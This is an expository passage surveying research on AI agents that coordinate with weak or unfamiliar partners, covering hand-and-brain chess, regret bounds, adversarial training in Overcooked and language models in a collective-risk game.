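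In hand and brain, the most successful agent used tree search as the brain, but its teammate's moves lost about 0.2 points more than the moves Maia would have chosen by itself. The benefit seems to have come from the opponents' mistakes. When the tree-search agent made Maia switch to the move the agent had selected, the opposing team lost 4.8 points on its next move, compared with 3.8 after Leela did the same. A strong brain gives a weak hand only limited help, since Maia playing alone scored 40% against a team with Leela as the brain and Maia as the hand.

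### Is it worth more to model the opponent or the partner?

Hamade and colleagues also tested two partial versions of the look-ahead agent. One considered only the opponents' next move, so it could set traps but not help its own Maia. The other assumed that Leela would always make the opponents' next move, so it had no reason to set traps and planned only for its own Maia. In the coin-flip format, the trap-setting version scored 62.5%, the helping version 57.0%, and the full agent 66.5%.

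Modelling the opponent was therefore worth 12.5 points above an even score, and modelling the partner was worth 7. Modelling the opponent also gained more when measured move by move. The full agent's tricking effect was 1.65 points larger than Leela's. Its helping effect was about 1.0 point larger, averaged over the two equally likely opponents.

These figures are compatible with the idea that misjudging a partner is worse than misjudging an opponent. They measure how much an agent gains from a better model, and in a contest that gain depends on how many mistakes the opponent makes. Here a beginner made half of the opposing team's moves. A team of two strong engines would make few mistakes for the agent to provoke, while the agent's own Maia would need as much help as before. Hamade and colleagues did not test such a team.

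The comparison also favours tricking because the tricking version has to predict only one move, while the helping version has to predict two and has a wrong model of the player who makes the first.

### When the weak player is someone else

In the main results, the look-ahead agent's model of Maia is a copy of Maia, so the only uncertainty is which move Maia will pick. Hamade and colleagues also tested the agent with other weak players. Both teams had the same kind of weak player, so an agent with a wrong model misjudged both its partner and the weak player on the other team. These results are from the coin-flip game against Leela's team.

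| Weak player in the agent's model | Actual weak player | Win share |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | Maia 1100 | 66.5% |
| Maia 1900 | Maia 1900 | 65.5% |
| Maia 1900 | Maia 1100 | 55.0% |
| Maia 1100 | Maia 1900 | 53.0% |
| Weakened Stockfish | Weakened Stockfish | 55.0% |
| Maia 1100 | Weakened Stockfish | 44.0% |
| Weakened Stockfish | Maia 1100 | 43.5% |

Maia 1900 imitates much better players than Maia 1100 does. The weakened version of Stockfish, another leading engine, is about as strong as Maia 1100 but makes different mistakes. Misjudging the weak player's skill lowered the look-ahead agent's score by more than 10 points. Expecting the wrong kinds of mistakes made it score lower than Leela, which had no model of the weak player. None of these agents limits its risk as the cautious poker programs do.

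Underestimating the weak player did more harm than overestimating it. Agents designed for Maia 1100 fell below 50% with Maia 1900 in three of the six combinations of agent and format, with a low of 37.5%. Agents designed for Maia 1900 never fell below 50% with Maia 1100. Hamade and colleagues suggest that agents designed for the weaker player take more risks to set traps, which backfire when a better player avoids them.

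Individual players are harder to predict than an average one. The researchers tested the look-ahead agent with programs that each imitate one of 23 Lichess players, but the agent predicted their moves using the general Maia model closest in rating. The agent's median score was 53.3%, and it was significantly ahead of Leela in 18 of the 23 cases. For one player rated 1650, replacing the general Maia with a model of that player raised the score from 57% to 68%.

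### Tests with people

Hamade and colleagues did not test people, but a later experiment did. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026), a program chose one move for a person, who then played the rest of the game. One version chose Stockfish's best move, which assumes perfect play afterwards. Another used a model of human play, based on 256 million positions, to choose the move with the best predicted result for a player with that person's rating.

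In simulated games from random positions, the second version's moves gained a little over 2 percentage points more than Stockfish's for players rated 800, and about 0.3 points more for players rated 2400. Detecting differences this small with people could take tens of thousands of games, so the researchers selected 100 positions in which the model predicted an advantage of at least 20 points, and 20 people played 600 games from them.

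Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the human-aware move than after Stockfish's move or the original human one (p < .001). The advantage over Stockfish's move was more than 35 points at the lowest level, but there was none at the highest. The model's predictions of how well strong players could follow up Stockfish's moves were therefore too low.

The experiment supports the claim that the best move depends on who plays next, but the positions were too unusual to show how much a typical player would gain. It also doesn't separate moves that helped the teammate from moves that tricked the opponent. The opponent was a program that imitates people, and the model predicted human mistakes from both sides, so a recommended move could have worked because it set a trap.

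An assistant that steps in often can also make its own human model less accurate, because the model assumes that the person will make every later move. In simulations, the human-aware version did better than Stockfish for players rated 800 even when it made up to half their moves. For players rated 2400, its advantage disappeared once it made more than about 5% of the moves.

People can misjudge a program too. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, had 21 people play hand and brain with a version of Maia rated 1500. On each turn, the person chose which role to take. Nobody told them how good the program was, and some assumed it was better than they were. After the program lost a knight, one player took the role of brain to "limit the amount of moves that the AI could screw up in". Another became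 convinced it was making bad moves on purpose.

These teams won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4 against programs rated close to the human player. Without games in which the same people played alone, this record does not show whether Maia helped. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, argues that researchers can show real synergy in a team only if they also measure how the person and the program each do alone.

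A weak partner may help if the team can tell when to listen to it. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) combined Maia and Leela into a simulated team that chooses between them instead of tossing a coin. The potential gain was large, but an expert could identify only a small share of the situations where each had the advantage.

### Invalid moves in a contest and in a team

Language models often make the more basic mistake of playing an illegal move. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition in which such mistakes could end a game. In Colonel Blotto, where two players secretly divide troops among battlefields, a player who submits two invalid moves in a row forfeits the game.

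Codenames has two teams of two. One member of each team gives one-word clues, and the other uses them to guess which words on the board belong to the team. An illegal clue ends the game immediately, so the guesser loses too and both opponents win. Mistakes in team chess also hurt a partner and help the other side.

In the final stage, such errors ended 8.5% of 1,491 Colonel Blotto games and 38.6% of 879 Codenames games. Only Colonel Blotto gives players a second chance, so the difference does not show that models are worse at cooperating.

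The top-ranked small model forfeited only 4 of its 69 Codenames games, but other players' errors ended another 34. *MINDGAMES* attributes all 34 to opponents. However, the published counts cover every game and have no category for teammates' errors, so some of the 34 were probably losses caused by a teammate. A model that follows the rules perfectly can still lose at Codenames because of a teammate's error, but in Colonel Blotto it can only gain from another player's invalid move.

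## Partners who adapt, and how many kinds of partner an agent can be ready for

An agent with a wrong model of its partner can correct it during play, sometimes after a single round. Suppose two players repeat the ten-lever game many times and see each other's choices. If one always pulls the same lever, the other can copy it from the second round on and lose very little. But if both players copy, one might start with lever 3 and the other with lever 7, and they will then swap levers every round and never match. If a player instead tosses a coin after each mismatch to decide whether to copy its partner or repeat its own choice, the two will match after two more rounds on average, whether the partner always pulls the same lever, always copies or also tosses a coin.

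This rule works with three kinds of partner. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that no rule works with every kind, even if the partner forgives all early mistakes.

### Partners who react to exploration

In Loftin and Oliehoek's setting, Alice and Bob play a game with the same payoff table forever. Alice knows the payoffs but not Bob's strategy, which may depend on everything both have done so far. Her adaptive regret here is the average payoff she could have had by repeating the best single action from the start, minus the average payoff she actually gets. The first average accounts for how Bob would have reacted to her repeating that action.

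A small example shows how exploring can spoil later cooperation. The table gives Alice's payoffs.

| | Bob plays 1 | Bob plays 2 | Bob plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible Bob plays 1 until Alice first plays 2, then plays 3 forever. Another plays 2 until Alice first plays 1, then also plays 3 forever. If Alice tries both actions to find out which Bob she has, she earns 1 per round from then on with either of them, instead of the 2 she would have earned by playing the right action from the start. The best she can do is toss a coin once to choose an action and stick with it. She then averages 1.5 per round, for a regret of 0.5.

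These Bobs never forgive, which may seem unrealistic. Earlier learning algorithms avoided the problem by assuming that Alice can reliably estimate any action's long-run payoff from a limited test. But this assumption excludes some natural learners, such as a Bob who uses fictitious play and responds to how often Alice has taken each action so far. If she has pulled one lever for 1,000 rounds, he will not follow her to a second until she has pulled that one for about 1,000 rounds too. If she gives up after 500, she will wrongly conclude that the second lever does not work.

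Loftin and Oliehoek therefore make a weaker assumption, which fictitious play satisfies in team games. Bob's strategy is "open-ended" if committing to an action always leads to the same long-run average, whatever Alice did before. Alice can always recover from a mistake, but she doesn't know how long it will take. In a game with N ≥ 3 matching levers, they prove that for any learning rule Alice uses, there is an open-ended Bob with whom her regret is at least

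½ × [(N − 2)/N − δ]²,

where δ can be as small as we like. With ten levers, this is about 0.32 out of a possible 1, and with very many levers it approaches ½.

The proof constructs a Bob to suit Alice's learning rule. In the first case, her rule always settles on one lever eventually. Bob pulls levers at random until she has almost certainly settled. With ten levers, she must settle on at least one of them at most a tenth of the time. From then on, Bob pulls that lever whenever she pulled it in the previous round, and otherwise continues at random. Alice has usually settled on a different lever and earns 0.1 per round, although the lever she rarely settles on would have earned her 1.

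If she never stops exploring, Bob works out how long she is likely to stay with her current lever and pulls at random for that long. He would match her from then on if she stayed, but she almost always switches before then. She again averages about 0.1, although keeping to any one lever would have earned her 1. Combining the two constructions gives the bound above for rules that sometimes settle and sometimes don't.

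This Bob is an unusual partner because he has to know Alice's learning rule and, if the two share a payoff, he wastes his own rewards as well as hers. For some learning rules, no computer program could carry out his strategy, and Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a program could learn to cooperate with every open-ended partner that is itself a program. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out agents learning to cooperate with people, but it does imply that they need some assumption about how their partners react. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that a partner's reactions make sense given what the partner believes about the agent.

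### Why low regret is enough against opponents

In a zero-sum game, an agent needs no such assumption. The usual measure in repeated games is external regret, which compares the agent's total payoff with that of the best single action against the moves the other player actually made. Many learning rules keep this small against anyone. One of them, multiplicative weights, gives more probability to actions that would have done well so far. With N actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and T rounds, its expected external regret is at most

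√(T ln N / 2),

a standard bound that Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) use in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*. The total grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

This secures the value of a zero-sum game. The proportions in which the opponent takes its actions over the whole match amount to a mixed policy. By the minimax theorem, at least one of the agent's actions earns the value or more against that policy, and the agent does almost as well as its best action. In the earlier contest, whose value is 5 and whose payoffs run from 0 to 10, the agent averages at least 4.94 over 10,000 rounds. The guarantee holds even if the opponent reacts to everything the agent does and knows its learning rule.

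The same calculation applies in the team version of that game, but there it guarantees only about half of the joint optimum. Low external regret does not imply that the players cooperate well. In an example from Loftin and colleagues, two players each choose A or B. Each earns 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if they differ. If they settle on B, neither has any external regret, because A would have earned nothing against a partner who kept choosing B.

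External regret is misleading if the partner reacts to the agent's choices. Suppose the partner always copies the agent's last choice. An agent that keeps choosing B earns 1 per round and has no external regret, but it could switch to A, earn 0 once, and earn 2 in every later round. The Bobs who never forgive cause the same problem. Once Bob switches to action 3, both of Alice's actions earn 1, so her external regret stops growing even though she keeps losing half of what she could have earned.

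Judging strategies by external regret can even favour defection over cooperation. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Two players who use tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move, earn 0.6 per round. Two players who minimise external regret end up defecting and earn 0.2. Yet tit-for-tat has the higher external regret, because defecting would have earned more if the partner had kept cooperating regardless.

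Liu and colleagues propose a measure that accounts for the other players' reactions. They confirm that no learner can keep it low in every case, then show that learners can do so if, among other conditions, players behave similarly after similar histories. That condition excludes partners who permanently change their behaviour because of one early move.

### Partners from a population with shared habits

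Loftin and colleagues study games that last a fixed number of rounds, in which the players' payoffs are private and may differ. They assume that each member of a population of partners has low external regret whoever it plays with, and that any two members do nearly as well together as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both. The agent succeeds if its partner earns about as much as it would in the worst such equilibrium.

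Both assumptions are necessary. If members had low regret but didn't cooperate well with each other, they might always settle on poor equilibria, and even unlimited records of their games might not show the agent how to do better with them. If they cooperated well with each other but didn't have low regret, they might punish a single mistake forever, so an outsider would have to imitate them perfectly.

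Even with both assumptions, the agent needs to have seen the population play. Members might begin with a private sequence of moves, like a handshake, and play cautiously with anyone who gets it wrong. With two actions and a five-round handshake, there are 1,024 possible openings. By Loftin and colleagues' formula, an agent that has seen half of them fails with 48% of partners, and it must have seen about 918 to fail with at most 10%.

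In Loftin and colleagues' "imitate-then-commit" strategy, however, the agent imitates members only long enough to reach a good pattern of play. It then commits to a fixed way of choosing actions under which a partner who responds well earns, on average, at least as much as before. Because the partner has low regret, it will learn to respond well.

This greatly reduces the data that the agent needs. Suppose there are two actions, one possible set of payoffs and 20 rounds. According to the paper's bound, about 17 million recorded games are enough for the agent to imitate a real member's first five rounds of play to within a total variation distance of 0.1. For all 20 rounds, the same bound gives about 7 × 10¹⁷ games. The real requirements may be lower, but even 17 million is far more than the few thousand human games available to competitors in the Hanabi challenge.

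### A wider range of partners

The more kinds of partner an agent has to be ready for, the less well it can coordinate with any of them. Suppose the players of the lever game have to choose the same word from a list of 100, instead of the same lever, and earn 1 when they match. An agent that knows its partner will use one of k words can guarantee 1/k on average. It can guarantee 1 if both players belong to a group that always says the first word, 0.2 if the partner might use any of five words, and 0.01 if the partner might use any of the 100.

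Two people who have to name the same side of a coin can probably do better than chance, because each can guess that the other will say "heads". An agent that knows nothing about its partner has no basis for that guess. Knowing that the partner is a person is therefore useful, even if the agent knows nothing about that particular person.

An agent's guarantee is its worst result across the kinds of partner it might meet, so adding another kind can never raise it. Designers can accept a weaker guarantee in return for a better average. If nine partners in ten say "heads", an agent that always says "heads" averages 0.9 but earns nothing with the tenth.

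An agent that must be ready for many kinds of partner loses less when it plays repeated rounds with the same one. If the partner always says the same word, the agent can listen once and then repeat it, earning at least 19 points in 20 rounds however many words there are. It can still lose points while it finds out which partner it has. *ConventionPlay* (2026) makes this point about agents trained with a population of partners, which may earn less with a given partner than an agent that specialises in that partner.

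This is consistent with the results in Overcooked, even though practice with more varied partners raised scores there. Those experiments tested agents with unfamiliar partners, for whom the narrowly trained agents were completely unprepared. Training with a wider range of partners helps an agent if it adds partners like those the agent will meet. Widening the range further makes the agent prepare for partners who never appear.

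### Worst-case training and sabotage

The widest range of partners includes those who want the agent to fail. Training against the most damaging opponent makes sense in a two-player zero-sum game because it pushes the agent towards its security level. In a team task, however, the same method would pair the agent with a saboteur.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* with a small team game in which both players lose 1 if the partner plays action E, whatever the agent does. A partner trained to minimise the agent's reward always plays E, so the agent learns nothing, because none of its actions would have helped. In less extreme games, the agent learns to choose actions that earn a small reward without any help and to avoid those that depend on a partner.

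Lauffer and colleagues' solution is to allow only partners whose policy is a best response to at least one policy the agent might use. E fails this test. An allowed partner can still choose an action that suits a different choice by the agent, so the agent has something to learn. In their example, it learns to mix evenly between two actions, which earns at least 0.5 on average with every allowed partner.

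This rule changes nothing in a two-player zero-sum game, because the opponent who hurts the agent most also gains the most, and so is already playing a best response to the agent. Worst-case training needs an extra condition in team tasks because a partner can hurt the agent only by hurting itself.

To apply the rule in larger games, Lauffer and colleagues give each adversary a separate training partner, called a manipulator. The adversary learns only to score well with its manipulator, while the manipulator learns to play so that the adversary picks up habits the agent can't handle. The researchers discard the manipulator after training.

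They tested the method in a game where two players who cannot see each other collect red or green coins and earn a reward for choosing the same colour. The table shows average rewards.

| How the agent trained | At the end of training | With a saboteur | With an allowed partner that minimises its reward | With an allowed partner that maximises its regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
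| Worst-case reward, any partner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-case reward, allowed partners | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Worst-case regret, any partner | 0.13 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Worst-case regret, allowed partners | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

An agent trained to maximize its worst-case reward, with any partner allowed, earned nothing with anyone. An agent trained to minimize its worst-case regret, also with any partner allowed, did better but never averaged more than 0.50. The self-play agent did well with one of the allowed adversaries but badly with the other, so a single search can miss a serious weakness.

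The same approach found a weakness in a self-play agent in Cramped Room, the smallest Overcooked kitchen, where separately trained self-play agents usually work well together. The agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with an adversary that the method had trained. It relied on both players moving round each other clockwise, and the adversary went the other way. Unlike the saboteur's behaviour, this is a reasonable way to move, and a person might do it too.

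Sabotage can also spoil attempts to create varied training partners. Some methods reward agents for scoring well with their own copies and badly with other agents, to encourage them to develop different conventions. In Cramped Room, agents trained by two such methods scored 220 and 240 with their own copies and about 2 or less with others. Lauffer and colleagues found that these agents recognised unfamiliar partners and blocked them by standing in front of the plates, instead of learning different conventions. One of the two methods, CoMeDi, includes a measure meant to prevent sabotage, according to *JaxAHT* (2026), a library for comparing such methods.

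The best-response rule excludes saboteurs but still allows very unusual conventions. In the word game, every word is the best response to a partner who says it, so the rule excludes no word and the guarantee remains 1/n. The agent needs some information about which conventions its partners are likely to use.

### Regret and realistic partners

Another way to discourage sabotage is to choose training partners by regret, which is how much less the agent earns with a partner than a best response would. *ROTATE* (2025) repeatedly creates teammates that produce high regret. A partner who ruins every game produces none, because no player could do better with it. But a partner can produce a lot of regret by cooperating only with players who know a secret handshake and sabotaging everyone else. To reduce this problem, *ROTATE* also measures regret from individual positions in the game.

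*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) starts with a fixed list of training partners and lets an imaginary opponent choose how often each appears. The agent tries to maximise its payoff and the opponent tries to minimise it, so the two play a zero-sum game even though the agent and its partners cooperate. The minimax theorem therefore applies, and an agent that solves the game has a guaranteed minimum average payoff for any mixture of partners on the list. The guarantee does not cover other partners, but in experiments that included unfamiliar ones, Villin and colleagues found their approach more robust than self-play or training with all partners equally often.

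In Villin and colleagues' method, the opponent can minimise the agent's payoff or maximise its regret. They recommend minimising payoff where a very bad result would be unacceptable, as in surgery. But a single partner with whom no agent could do well can then take up most of the training, a problem that also arises when Overcooked kitchens are chosen by low return.

*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) limits the adversary to partners from a generative model of cooperative play. The adversary can search for the most difficult partners the model can produce, but cannot change the model to create saboteurs. How well this prepares an agent for people depends on how much of human behaviour the model covers.

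*NestRL* (2026) also trains agents with partners who adapt. These agents succeeded more often with new adaptive partners than agents trained by the original methods. Success rates improved with every training method compared, which suggests that the choice of training partners mattered as well as the design of the agent. The improvement is consistent with the impossibility result, because training had prepared the agents for the ways the new partners adapted.

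### Language models beside scripted partners

An agent can play well with copies of itself by following a fixed habit, so doing so does not show that it adapts. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five language models with partners that followed simple scripts, which let the researchers calculate the best response exactly.

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, they privately put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and then see what everyone contributed. If the pool reaches 120, they keep what they have left; otherwise, they all lose it with probability p. This is a mixed-motive game because everyone wants the group to avoid the loss, but each player would rather have the others contribute.

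Each model played with five identical partners at five levels of risk between 0.1 and 0.9. If the partners never contribute, the target is out of reach, and if they always contribute 4, they reach it without help, so the model should contribute nothing in either case. If they always contribute 2, the model has to add 20 in total to reach the target, which is worthwhile only when the risk is at least one half. The same is true of partners who copy the group's average, because they start with 2 and stay there.

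| Partners | Best total contribution | Games with the best possible expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always contribute 0 | 0 | 0 of 250 |
| Always contribute 2 | 0 at low risk, 20 at high risk | 93 of 250 |
| Always contribute 4 | 0 | 0 of 250 |
| Copy the group | 0 at low risk, 20 at high risk | 93 of 250 |

The models found the best response in 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 they contributed exactly 20, an equal share of the target. They contributed about this much in most other settings too, and they never found the best response when it was to contribute nothing.

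This is a strict test of adaptation because, with partners who never contribute, a single contribution in the first round makes the result suboptimal, even though the model can't yet know what its partners will do. Contributions after the outcome is certain are better evidence, because they are wasted whatever the model believes about its partners. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna almost stopped contributing at that point, while Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 still wasted between 8 and 16 units per game on average. Arithmetic errors may explain some of this waste, since the models had to add up the pool themselves.

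Most of the models responded to their partners but hardly to the level of risk. Across the three kinds of partner who gave fixed amounts, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok 4.20. The level of risk explained at most 5%, compared with half for a player who always chose the best response. Qwen3-235B responded to its partners in the wrong direction, contributing most to the groups that could not reach the target.

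One unexpected partner can sharply lower the payoffs in a group of models. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, usually by contributing exactly 2 each per round. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen3-235B usually contributed nothing in the last round. At a risk of 0.9, a player who has contributed a full share keeps 20 units if the group succeeds but only 2 on average if it falls 2 units short. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to contribute slightly more than necessary, so they could make up for Qwen3-235B's missing contribution.
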